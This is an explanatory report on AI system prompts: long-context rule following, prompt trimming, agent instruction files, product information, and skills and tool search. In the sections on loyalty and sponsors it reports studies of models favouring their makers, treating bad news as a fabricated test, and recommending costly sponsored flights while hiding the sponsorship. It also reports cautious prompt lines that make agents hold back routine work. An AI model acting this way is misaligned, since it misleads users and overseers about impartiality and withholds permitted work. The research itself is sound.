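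In Chroma's test closest to using a chat assistant, models answered 306 questions about past conversations, such as how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Chroma gave each model either the relevant passages, about 300 tokens, or the whole history, about 113,000 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting the models reason first improved their answers with both versions, but a gap remained. Chroma did not establish why. The amount of text doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because in another test models found a sentence hidden among essays more easily when the essays' sentences were in random order.

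Eliav's second experiment tested newer models on an encyclopedia of invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so they could not know the answers from training. Eliav varied its length from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98 percent of the simple factual questions correctly. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash still answered at least 93 percent correctly, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67 and 87 percent, depending on how the text was formatted.

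The extracted Claude prompts discussed earlier averaged roughly 36,000 tokens, a length at which simple lookup works almost perfectly, so a current model should have little trouble finding a clearly worded fact in one. But Eliav's questions named the star system or guild they were about, which made the search easy. Chroma's results suggest that models would have trouble with vaguer questions even in shorter prompts.

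Questions with a false premise caused problems at much shorter prompt lengths. Eliav asked models to confirm a wrong figure, for example that a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gave 412,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 14 percent of such questions at 16,000 tokens and 70 percent at 64,000, a length at which it still answered nearly all the simple questions. Sonnet 5 declined 15 percent at 2,000 tokens and 79 percent at 512,000. The models almost never accepted the false figure. When Eliav asked about facts missing from the text, they never invented an answer in 5,760 attempts. At least for questions of this kind, the main risk with these models in a very long text is an unhelpful reply.

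To check their rewriting method, Anand and Chattaraj padded a list of 20 instructions with extra tokens. Neither experiment above lengthened the instructions themselves. With the padding, Sonnet 4.6's compliance dropped from 63 to 49 percent, but the two weaker models did slightly better. This is a single comparison at one list length, so it is only weak evidence that wordiness by itself can reduce compliance.

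### Long conversations

A system prompt stays in the context window throughout a conversation, but its share of the text shrinks as the conversation grows. Mu and colleagues tested whether models keep following its rules. One of their 14 prompts, all based on real ones, was for an assistant that writes sales emails and must refuse other topics. In one test, a user asks it to write an email to Apple's chief executive for help cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o declined and offered to help with a sales email, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote the message.

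In another set of tests, Mu and colleagues placed 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, before the final request. A model they had trained stopped following its system prompt more often when the examples were spread over several turns than when all were in one message, and more examples made this worse. The reasoning model o3-mini was much better than GPT-4o at finding the relevant rule in a long conversation, but its advantage was smaller when a user directly contradicted the rule. Finding an instruction and giving it priority therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

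Models still have trouble with long conversations. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations with constraints taken from real chats. Models followed the constraints less well as the conversations went on, and when they had several to follow at once, accuracy fell by more than 40 percent. The constraints came from users, so this is only indirect evidence about system prompts. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) describes models that can repeat a constraint on request and still break it. If that is common, asking an assistant whether it remembers a rule is a poor test of whether it will follow it.

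The decline has limits, and training also helps. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* cites research in which a model's drift from its goal leveled off. After Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of good and bad responses to realistic system prompts, it followed such prompts better than GPT-4o mini on all their benchmarks. The effect of *DIAL* (2026), a method that adjusts a model's internal activity to keep it on a chosen concept, also weakened over ten turns, but training on long contexts reduced the drift.

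A simpler remedy is to repeat the instruction. In the *DIAL* experiments, when every turn restated the concept, a combination of prompting and internal adjustment kept it best. This may be why Anthropic's chat app inserts a reminder into long conversations, even though the original rules are still in the system prompt.

### Claude Code after the 80 percent cut

Anthropic said in July 2026 that it had cut over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5, Fable 5 and similar models. One of the main reasons it gave was conflicting instructions. Its staff had read records of their own sessions and found requests in which the system prompt, skills and the user's message contradicted each other. A single request might contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but Anthropic says the conflicts made Claude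 think harder.

In the old system prompt, Anthropic told Claude to write no comments in code by default, never to write one longer than a short line, and not to create planning documents unless the user asked. Anthropic had added such rules because older models often wrote incorrect comments. It accepted that the rules would sometimes be wrong, for instance when a complicated function needed a long explanation. In the new prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to write code like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". Claude can apply this standard to any project, and the standard is less likely to conflict with the wishes of a user who prefers plenty of comments.

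Anthropic also deleted repetition. Claude Code's prompt used to explain tools that already had their own descriptions, because earlier models sometimes needed an instruction repeated. Anthropic now keeps those explanations in the tool descriptions. It also moved the instructions for code review and verification into skills, so the 80 percent it removed from the prompt includes text that the model can still load when needed.

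Anthropic measured no loss on its own coding tests, but it did not publish the tests, the scores or the number of tasks, and a small test can easily miss a real loss. Coding scores might also be a poor measure of the behaviour that the old rules were meant to control. A program can pass every test and still contain far too many comments, and Anthropic gave no figures for unwanted comments, unrequested files or user satisfaction. It also reported no results for tasks other than coding, so its experience doesn't show that a chat assistant could lose 80 percent of its prompt without harm.

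The account also doesn't show that the shorter prompt made Claude a better programmer. Anthropic made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell whether removing contradictions, repetition or rarely used text made the most difference, if any of them did. Still, the result suggests that much of the old text no longer helped these models on these tasks.

Anthropic seems to have kept the long version of Claude Code's prompt for its less capable models. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a newsletter article based on prompts captured from outside the company, reports that the prompt for Opus 4.8 shrank by about 70 percent, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received the full set of rules, including the rule against comments. If the capture is accurate, Anthropic thinks the right length depends on the model. Anand and Chattaraj's finding that weaker models gain more from explicit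 structure is consistent with this.

Other Anthropic guides warn about instructions that are no longer useful. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers to reconsider which instructions, tools and guardrails a more capable model still needs. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes how cautious lines can accumulate across a system prompt and an agent's own notes until the agent asks for approvals it doesn't need or holds back routine work, even if each line was sensible when someone added it.

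### Coding agents with and without instruction files

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's internal tests, but they can run a similar experiment with the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. Such a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in a project's main folder and describes its layout, tools and conventions. The agent's software loads it into the context, so it works much like an addition to the system prompt. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

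In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects that had no instruction file for agents, and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written one. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with two OpenAI models, and Qwen Code. Each agent attempted the tasks both without an instruction file and with one that an AI model had generated. On the 138 tasks, the agents also worked with the developers' own file, which averaged 641 words. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed a set of tests.

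Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set of tasks and by 2 points on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Costs rose more clearly, by an average of 20 to 23 percent per task with generated files and by up to 19 percent with developers' files.

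Much of the extra cost came from agents following the files' instructions. They ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the recommended tools. For example, agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. GPT-5.2 also spent 14 to 22 percent more tokens on reasoning. Descriptions of the project's layout did not reduce the number of steps agents took to reach the code that needed changing. The length of a file had no significant effect on the results.

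The files therefore changed how the agents worked without making them noticeably more successful. The extra work may still be useful, because the measure didn't cover security, speed or whether the code followed the team's conventions. A developer might pay more for code that colleagues will accept. Agents may also need less help with Python than with any other language, because models are trained on so much of it.

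Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with newer models and 17 tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 53 percent of its tasks without a context file and 56 percent with one that was always in the context. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the figures were 59 and 57 percent. Giving the agents files to open when needed did not raise success either. By Khatri's calculation, an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point difference only 57 percent of the time, so the study can't rule out a useful effect. Detecting a 10-point difference would take at least 120 tasks.

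Khatri also looked at attempts that narrowly failed. In one, the agent built all of a subtle optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it chose to retry a failed login when the task called for renewing the login in advance. These were failures of skill or judgement that a description of the project would not have prevented.

However, Lulla and colleagues (2026), whose study Khatri summarises, found that agents finished faster and produced fewer tokens with an AGENTS.md file. Khatri suggests that the results differ because the studies used different agents, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex as well as Claude Code, so the contents of the files may matter more.

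### When an added instruction helps

One of Khatri's three projects supports that explanation. The instruction file for opshin, a specialised compiler, included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its context, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the average task took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. This rests on only five tasks and isn't statistically significant, and Codex showed no such gain. Still, it makes sense that the warning would work, because it is short, applies to almost every task in the project, and gives the agent a fact it could otherwise learn only by wasting 20 minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also argues that a narrow rule which prevents a known failure can lower the total cost, even though the model has to read it every time.

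An added instruction can also correct a habit. Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes stops partway through a long task and lists what remains to be done, especially when its effort setting, which controls how much it thinks, is low or medium. Anthropic recommends giving the model an instruction in the system prompt to keep working while any of the user's task remains. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 with and without the claude.ai system prompt showed that safety instructions can help too.

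Sometimes it is better to delete an instruction before adding one. Fable 5.1 writes fewer progress updates than Fable 5, and users may see nothing for minutes. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* advises developers to first remove old lines such as "hold all findings for the final response", which they may have written for more talkative models, and to add a short request for updates only if that isn't enough. If a developer added the request but kept the old line, the prompt would contain the kind of conflict that Anthropic found in Claude Code.

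Instructions hardly change some behaviour. When Anthropic told Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating, the model still deliberated at medium effort and above. Developers who want quicker replies to easy questions have to lower the effort setting rather than add to the prompt.

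## What does information about the vendor's own products do to the answers?

Product information in a system prompt can make an assistant's answers about itself more accurate, but it goes out of date and may make the assistant more likely to favour its maker.

### The product information in the Opus 5 prompt

In Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026, the product information section is about 725 words long, or 18 percent of the roughly 4,080 words in the published text.

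| Subject | Words (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Apps and other ways to use Claude | 210 |
| The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | 140 |
| Other Claude models and their API names | 130 |
| Limits of Claude's product knowledge, and links for support | 90 |
| Which model this is, and why earlier replies may differ | 60 |
| Settings | 55 |
| Advice on writing prompts | 40 |

The part on apps names eight products besides the chat app, from Claude Code to add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint, and describes most of them in a few words. The part on models gives the exact names developers must put in their code, such as `claude-opus-5-5`. The settings are features a user can switch on, including web search and memory. A separate section of about 175 words covers the rerouting of some Fable questions to Opus 5. If that section also counts as product information, the share rises to 22 percent.

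The prompt contains no prices or message limits. When someone asks about them, Claude is supposed to say it doesn't know and give the support site's address. Anthropic doesn't explain this rule, but prices and limits change often, and a wrong answer can be expensive. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund under a policy that didn't exist, and that the airline eventually had to honour it.

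### Why a model needs these facts

Users ask models about themselves, but a model's training data contains little or nothing about the finished model. Willison thinks asking such questions is mostly a bad idea, but because people will ask them anyway, he thinks it sensible to give models at least a few details. In May 2025 he asked Claude Opus 4 through the API, with no system prompt, which model it was. It replied that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, but didn't give its version. The chat app's system prompt included the model's full name.

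Other models have made worse mistakes. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked several models questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" through the API. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both said they were Claude 2.0. The question was leading, but a model that knew its own identity would have corrected it. *STEMMA* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tests with prompts meant to confuse models about who made them. Models that named the wrong company usually named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

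The notice about the suspension of Fable 5 covers events after Opus 5's knowledge cutoff. Willison (2026) describes it as a way to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers about the export controls. Only about 55 of its 140 words cover what happened, and the rest are instructions on how to discuss it, including not to deny that it happened.

That instruction makes sense because Claude models have been suspicious of bad news about Anthropic. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave models real news stories that reflected badly on AI companies. In at least 23 replies to stories published after their knowledge cutoffs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 suggested they might be facing a test. In one, Sonnet 4.6 wondered whether the user wanted to see if it would believe "fabricated documents that cast Anthropic negatively". A model like that could easily tell a user that the suspension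 never happened. The notice therefore makes Claude more truthful about an episode that Anthropic might prefer people to forget. However, the only source the notice offers for further reading is Anthropic's own statement.

### "No documentation access"

Anthropic states in the prompt that Claude "has no documentation access", but two sentences earlier it says that Claude can search the documentation for Claude Tag, which lets people give Claude tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. Both statements might be true, but in different chats. The published text is for chats with web search turned off, where Claude presumably can't open the documentation. Anthropic may have written the sentence about Claude Tag for chats with search turned on and then used it in every version. It avoids this problem in the suspension notice by telling Claude to look for newer information only "when it can search".

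The contradiction could affect Claude's answer to a question such as what Claude Tag costs. Under one instruction Claude can search the Claude Tag pages, under another it should say that it doesn't know and point to the support site, and under a third it should suggest asking the Claude inside that product. The second instruction also covers "anything related to Claude or Anthropic", which, taken literally, would rule out most of the answers that the rest of the section allows. Claude evidently doesn't take it literally, but it has to infer what Anthropic meant. These instructions were already in the July version, and Anthropic hadn't changed them by November.

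### From July to November

Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French page with the prompt in English, gives the version of 24 July. Between that text and the one of 9 November there are about 15 edits, and seven of them concern products:

- a new sentence on voice mode, including its use in cars
- a new list of the latest models
- new API names for those models
- new names for the current Mythos-tier models, the tier above Opus
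- a shorter description of Fable's extra safety measures
- the addition of Claude for Google Workspace
- a longer list of Fable models whose users may get Opus 5 instead

Six of the seven edits only update facts. The seventh, the change to Fable's safety measures, may also reflect a new policy. Of the other eight edits, seven concern Claude's behaviour and one changes a spelling.

Product facts therefore account for nearly half of the edits but very little of the growth. The seven edits to product facts added about 50 words, while the whole prompt grew by about 890. Five of the seven edits made between 30 October and 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, were to product facts. Someone has to check these facts at every launch.

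Anthropic missed some of them. In November the prompt still described the rerouting of Fable questions as "very recent", although it had begun in June. It also still quoted a company blog post that calls Opus 5 Anthropic's "next-most-capable model" after Fable, though the prompt also lists the newer Opus 5.5. Claude may quote that post to users.

An outdated list of models is a bigger problem. The Fable 5.1 prompt is dated 1 September, but the archive has no new version of the Opus 5 prompt until 30 October. Until then, the published Opus 5 prompt still listed Fable 5 among the most recent models. If the app was using that text, someone who asked Opus 5 in October about the newest Fable model would have received a wrong answer, probably a confident one. Anthropic may have updated the running prompt without recording it, so we can't tell from the archive whether this happened.

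The app gives Claude the current date, but the list of models is undated, so Claude can't tell whether it is two days or two months old. There is a general warning that details may have changed, but a phrase such as "as of 24 July" would let Claude and the user work out how old the list is.

### One line that changes a model's preferences

Product information can also affect answers to questions that aren't about the vendor's products. The best evidence is for its shortest part, the line identifying the model.

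Lehr and colleagues ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models. In the basic task, a model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, then writes one of the names after each word. A neutral model would match its own name with pleasant words and its rival's with unpleasant ones about half the time. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so between 87 and 98 percent of the time.

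When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through the API, the preference disappeared. They suspected that the model could no longer identify itself without the website's system prompt, which reportedly begins by stating that the model is ChatGPT. To test this, they added one line to the system prompt giving the model either its true identity or a rival's.

| How GPT-4o was tested | GPT preferred to Claude | GPT preferred to Gemini |
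|---|---|---|
| Website | 90% | 98% |
| API, no identity given | 51% | 53% |
| API, told it is ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| API, told it is the rival | under 1% | under 1% |

The preference also extended to the company. When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the model favoured OpenAI over Google 98 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when the prompt identified it as Gemini. Its opinions of chief executives changed less. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman even when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, perhaps because Pichai has the better reputation in its training data.

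The researchers also asked for advice on realistic decisions, which are closer to ordinary use than word games. In one case, GPT-4o rated the safety of medical chatbots that a hospital was considering, on a seven-point scale. When told that it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-based chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-based one 4.61. When told that it was Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. Across all the decisions, which also covered job candidates and security software, the models' ratings favoured the option linked to their assigned identity about 66 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased lowered this only to 65 percent.

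Most rating differences were under a quarter of a point, and Gemini was less consistent than GPT-4o. Even when told that it was Gemini, it rated a Claude-based chatbot as safer than a Gemini-based one. The main experiments used models that are now old and that answer without reasoning first, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models weren't simply playing a role, because the instruction to be neutral made so little difference. This isn't conclusive, because a model could play ChatGPT and still judge its answers to be fair. The distinction hardly matters to a vendor, since the line changes the answers either way.

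The line identifying the model was enough to produce this effect, and an assistant needs that line to say correctly what it is. The finding doesn't show that a long list of products causes bias. If Anthropic deleted the other 700 words or so and kept the model's name, the effect would probably remain.

### Loyalty without a product list

Models show some preference for their maker even without the chat app's prompt. Finke and Casper tested 21 models from seven companies, selected from an API service where the published chat prompts don't apply. They gave the models 206 negative news stories with 25 kinds of question, such as whether the article was correct or what it said about the company. Other models scored how favourable the answers were.

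The researchers compared how models treated stories about their own maker and about other companies, adjusting for how bad each story was. On their scale, 0 means equal treatment and 1 means the greatest possible bias towards the maker. The average was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant bias. These averages are modest, although a usable assistant could never come close to 1. At each of the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model was the least biased, but the researchers warn that newer models may be better at detecting when they are being tested.

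*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary requests for advice. When a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment in an AI company, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. Because the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, the results can't be used to rank the companies fairly.

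They also had coding agents grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the opposite on one of two data sets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. This is more encouraging than what Lehr and colleagues found, though the models and the task were different.

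*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) covers brands in 42 product categories. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 percent of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15 percent. The models did not favour their makers' other products, and Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. The bias therefore seems to favour the assistant itself more than the company's whole range, which fits the experiments on identity.

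The study also ran a small check in which Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web. It answered the questions about brands in all 42 categories without searching. If that is typical, a recommendation depends on what the model learned in training and what is already in its context, even when the model can search.

### The same fact in a different place

A fact may also have a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann, Zafar and colleagues tested this with facts about the user. They told six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as "a Christian" or "a socialist", in either the system prompt or the user's message. The models then wrote 200 words about each group.

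A program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative versions across users, then averaged these gaps. A larger average means that a model's descriptions vary more with who is asking. For five of the six models, the average was higher when the fact about the user was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o, and close to zero for GPT-4o mini. In one example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help to preserve economic inequality, but it described centrists neutrally when the user's message gave the same fact.

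In a further test, the models ranked four cases, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant, by priority in each of 40 scenarios. For five of the six models, stating the user's group in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the model's usual answer than stating it in the message.

The comparison is seriously flawed, however, because the researchers also used the system prompt to tell the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am a socialist" or the equivalent. That instruction invites a partisan answer, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of where the information was placed. The experiment also tested personal characteristics, and models may respond differently to product facts. It is therefore weak evidence that moving a list of apps from one place to another would change how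 often a model mentions them.

Willison gives a simpler reason to expect some effect, which is that models tend to talk about what is in their system prompt because it is often much longer than the user's message. Vendors seem to know this. Anthropic introduces its product information with the words "in case the person asks", and in 2025 it told Claude not to mention the result of the US election unless it was relevant.

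### When the prompt favours a sponsor

The studies of self-preference measure bias that appears without a prompt encouraging it. Wu and colleagues instead tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, using a system prompt that suggested giving priority to certain airlines, which paid the booking company a commission. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

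Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 about 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 28 percent. Rewording the suggestion made no significant difference. On average, models recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64 percent) than to those who seemed poor (49 percent).

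The models stated no false facts about the flights, but they often left out facts that mattered. In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When the models brought up a sponsored flight anyway, they left out the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, which did comparatively well in the first test, left it out about 98 percent of the time.

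When the researchers strengthened the system prompt by telling the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often over 90 percent of the time.

Users may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of the experiments on 12 models and found that a user request of about 30 tokens removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them. The exception was harmful products, such as predatory loans, where a fair comparison doesn't help much. The request also helps only users who suspect that the answers might be biased.

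Advertising instructions may also make other answers slightly worse. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that prompting a model to serve ads lowered its scores on some standard tests by about 2 percent.

These experiments show how much a vendor could change the answers with a sentence or two, but they don't show that Anthropic or any other company does this for its own products. The published Opus 5 prompt contains no instruction to prioritize Anthropic's products.

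### Help or promotion?

Most of the product information in the published Opus 5 prompt reads like reference material rather than advertising. Claude may describe the other products "if the person asks". The only praise is the description of Opus 5 as "a powerful model for complex challenges". Two passages let Claude volunteer advice on writing prompts when relevant and bring up settings and features that might benefit the user. Both mainly help people get more out of an app they already have.

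The unpublished part of the prompt may go further. Extracted copies of the Opus 5 prompt reportedly include a tool for recommending Anthropic's other apps, though there is no official text to compare them with. Whether such a tool is a service or an advertisement depends largely on when Claude uses it. If someone asks whether Claude can work inside a spreadsheet, a link to Claude in Excel answers the question. The same link is promotion when someone asks which spreadsheet assistant to buy and Claude doesn't also name competing products.

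There is a reasonable case for letting Claude suggest Anthropic's other products unasked. Many people don't know what else the company offers, and someone who has spent an hour pasting spreadsheet cells into a chat window would probably be glad to hear of an add-in. Anthropic also knows its own products better than its rivals' and can describe its own more accurately. Users would be worse off if Claude could never mention Anthropic's products.

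The case against promotion is that users may mistake an assistant's suggestion for impartial advice. Wu and colleagues cite research finding that users seek information or practical guidance in nearly half of their conversations with assistants. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), an essay on advertising in chatbots, cites an analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. It also raises the possibility that a model's answers could reflect its corporate owners' biases. Anthropic's models already recommend Claude far more often than other companies' models do, so an instruction to promote Anthropic's apps would add to an existing preference.

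Anthropic says in Claude's constitution, which Finke and Casper quote, that it doesn't want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users". Finke and Casper also point to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which bars the large platforms it designates as gatekeepers from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. They suggest that developers train models to disclose conflicts of interest.

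The published Opus 5 prompt has detailed rules on treating politicians and parties equally, but no rule on comparing Claude with its competitors. A sentence or two could fill that gap, for example by telling Claude to name alternatives when someone asks what to buy and to disclose when Anthropic makes a product it recommends. The evidence from Claude Code suggests that asking for fairness can work, but the flight-booking tests show that vendors would have to check whether it does on each model.

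None of these studies measured how removing the product list from a real chat prompt changes the answers. Outsiders could test this on Opus 5 through the API by sending the same few hundred questions about spreadsheets, browsers and coding tools under the November prompt, with and without the list of apps. They would count how often Claude recommends an Anthropic product and how often it mentions a rival. Both versions would have to keep the model's name, because otherwise the test would also measure the effect that Lehr and colleagues found.

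## When should information sit in the system prompt, and when in a skill or a tool?

A vendor can shorten its system prompt by moving product information into a skill, putting it behind a tool, or leaving it on a documentation page for the model to look up. These are forms of progressive disclosure. The model starts with a short index, or only a way to search, and reads the full text when a task requires it. This keeps unneeded text out of most conversations, but it depends on the model identifying when the text is needed.

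### Skills, tool search and documentation pages

A skill loads in three steps, according to Anthropic's *Skills overview*. At the start, the model receives the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill. When a task matches a description, the model reads the instructions in the skill's main file, `SKILL.md`. It opens other files that the instructions refer to, such as templates or scripts, only when it needs them. Anthropic's *Why use Skills* explains that the files are stored on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that Claude can operate.

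The model decides whether to open a skill, and the software around it usually only encourages it to do so. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, instructs the model in its published *SKILLS_SYSTEM_PROMPT* to compare the user's task with the skill descriptions, read the matching file and follow it. The prompt ends with "When in doubt, check if a skill exists for the task!", which helps only if the model is uncertain.

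Tool search does a similar job for tool definitions. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, it works as follows:

1. The developer sends all the tool definitions to Anthropic's server but marks most of them as deferred.
2. The model at first sees only the search tool and the definitions that the developer didn't mark.
3. When the model needs something else, it searches with a text pattern or a plain-language query.
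4. The server compares the query with the names, descriptions and inputs of the deferred tools, and returns the three to five best matches.
5. The server adds the full definitions of those tools to the conversation, and the model calls the one it wants.

The new definitions go into the conversation and leave the opening text unchanged, so the cached copy of the prompt remains usable.

With skills, the list of descriptions is always in the model's context, but with tool search, the context may contain nothing about a deferred tool until the model searches. The model therefore needs some other indication that a suitable tool exists. For this reason, Anthropic advises developers to mention the available kinds of tools in the system prompt, such as Slack messaging or file management, and to keep the three to five most-used tools loaded.

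With a documentation page, the prompt only has to include a link. The vendor can update the page once for all models, whereas skills and tool definitions are separate copies that it also has to keep up to date. Anyone can read the page, but the model needs web access to open it and must then find the right passage in text written for people.

### Anthropic's results for tool search

Anthropic published its main results on tool search in November 2025, and it sells tool search as part of its developer platform. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example in which definitions for more than 50 tools took up about 72,000 tokens. Tool search reduced the total context before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

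Tool search also improved accuracy on tests with large tool libraries, from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points, but it started with fewer errors. Tool search removed about two fifths of them, compared with about half of Opus 4's.

Anthropic didn't say how many tasks it used, and its current documentation has no newer accuracy figures, so the benefit for a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 is unclear. According to the documentation, models choose tools less accurately once they have more than 30 to 50 available.

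Tool search also has drawbacks. Each search adds a round trip to the server, and with fewer than about 10 tools, loading every tool at the start is usually faster, according to Anthropic's *Tool search*, a guide for agent developers. Developers also can't combine tool search with sample tool calls in the definitions. In Anthropic's tests, those samples raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72 to 90 percent.

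### How much skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most widely used test of skills, ran 18 combinations of a model and an agent program on 87 tasks, with and without human-written skills. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved, by between 4 and 26 percentage points. BenchFlow, which led the project, makes the open-source software that ran the tests.

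This average probably overstates how much a skill would help with a randomly chosen task, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also defined a skill as a procedure, such as the standard method for estimating flood risk, and excluded plain factual reference. A list of apps and models is closer to factual reference, so the result is weak evidence about product information.

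Short skills helped much more than long ones. Pass rates rose by 19 to 22 points on tasks with compact or standard-length skills, but by less than one point on the five tasks with the longest skills. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the pass rate, for example by leading the agent to use a more elaborate method than the task needed.

Agents often left skills unopened. Codex with GPT-5.5 opened a relevant skill in 99 percent of runs, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in only 46 percent. The rate depended on the agent program as well as the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90 percent of runs with Google's own program, but in 54 percent with another program, OpenHands.

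In OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the task in 69 percent of the runs in which it opened a skill. The published figures imply that it solved about 34 percent of the others, the same as its score without any skills. Skills it didn't open seem not to have helped it, though the two groups of runs may have involved different tasks.

### More skills to choose from

Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill usually isn't the bottleneck. But the agents in their tests had only the skills for the task at hand, plus any that came with the agent program. University researchers have since tested agents on many of the same tasks with more skills to choose from.

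*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions.

| Skills available to Claude Opus 4.6 | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with an instruction to open them all | 55.4% |
| The right skills, with a free choice | 51.2% |
| The right skills among others that it doesn't need | 43.5% |
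| A search of about 34,000 skills, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| The same search without the right ones | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

When Claude could choose which skills to open, it opened all the right ones in 49 percent of runs, and in 31 percent when the list also included other skills. Opening a skill isn't always enough, either. Kimi K2.5 opened skills more often than Claude, but forcing it to open them all didn't improve its results. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10 percent of the cases with skills that it examined.

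Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills to the list of skills available to models. Three open-weight models opened 74 percent of the skills they needed with no irrelevant skills added, 53 percent with 100, and 27 percent with 1,000. With 1,000, they opened no skill in about half of the runs.

The models could still find 74 percent of the right skills when they only had to pick them from the list of 1,000, without doing the task. The content of the irrelevant descriptions mattered more than the list's length. When the researchers replaced those descriptions with placeholders of about the same length, on a subset of 10 tasks, the models opened 63 percent of the needed skills instead of 18 percent. The models seem to neglect the list while doing a task if many of the descriptions look plausible.

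A chat app is unlikely to list 1,000 skills. The long extracted text for Claude Fable 5.2 listed 44. With that many, these models would probably have missed between a third and half of the skills they needed.

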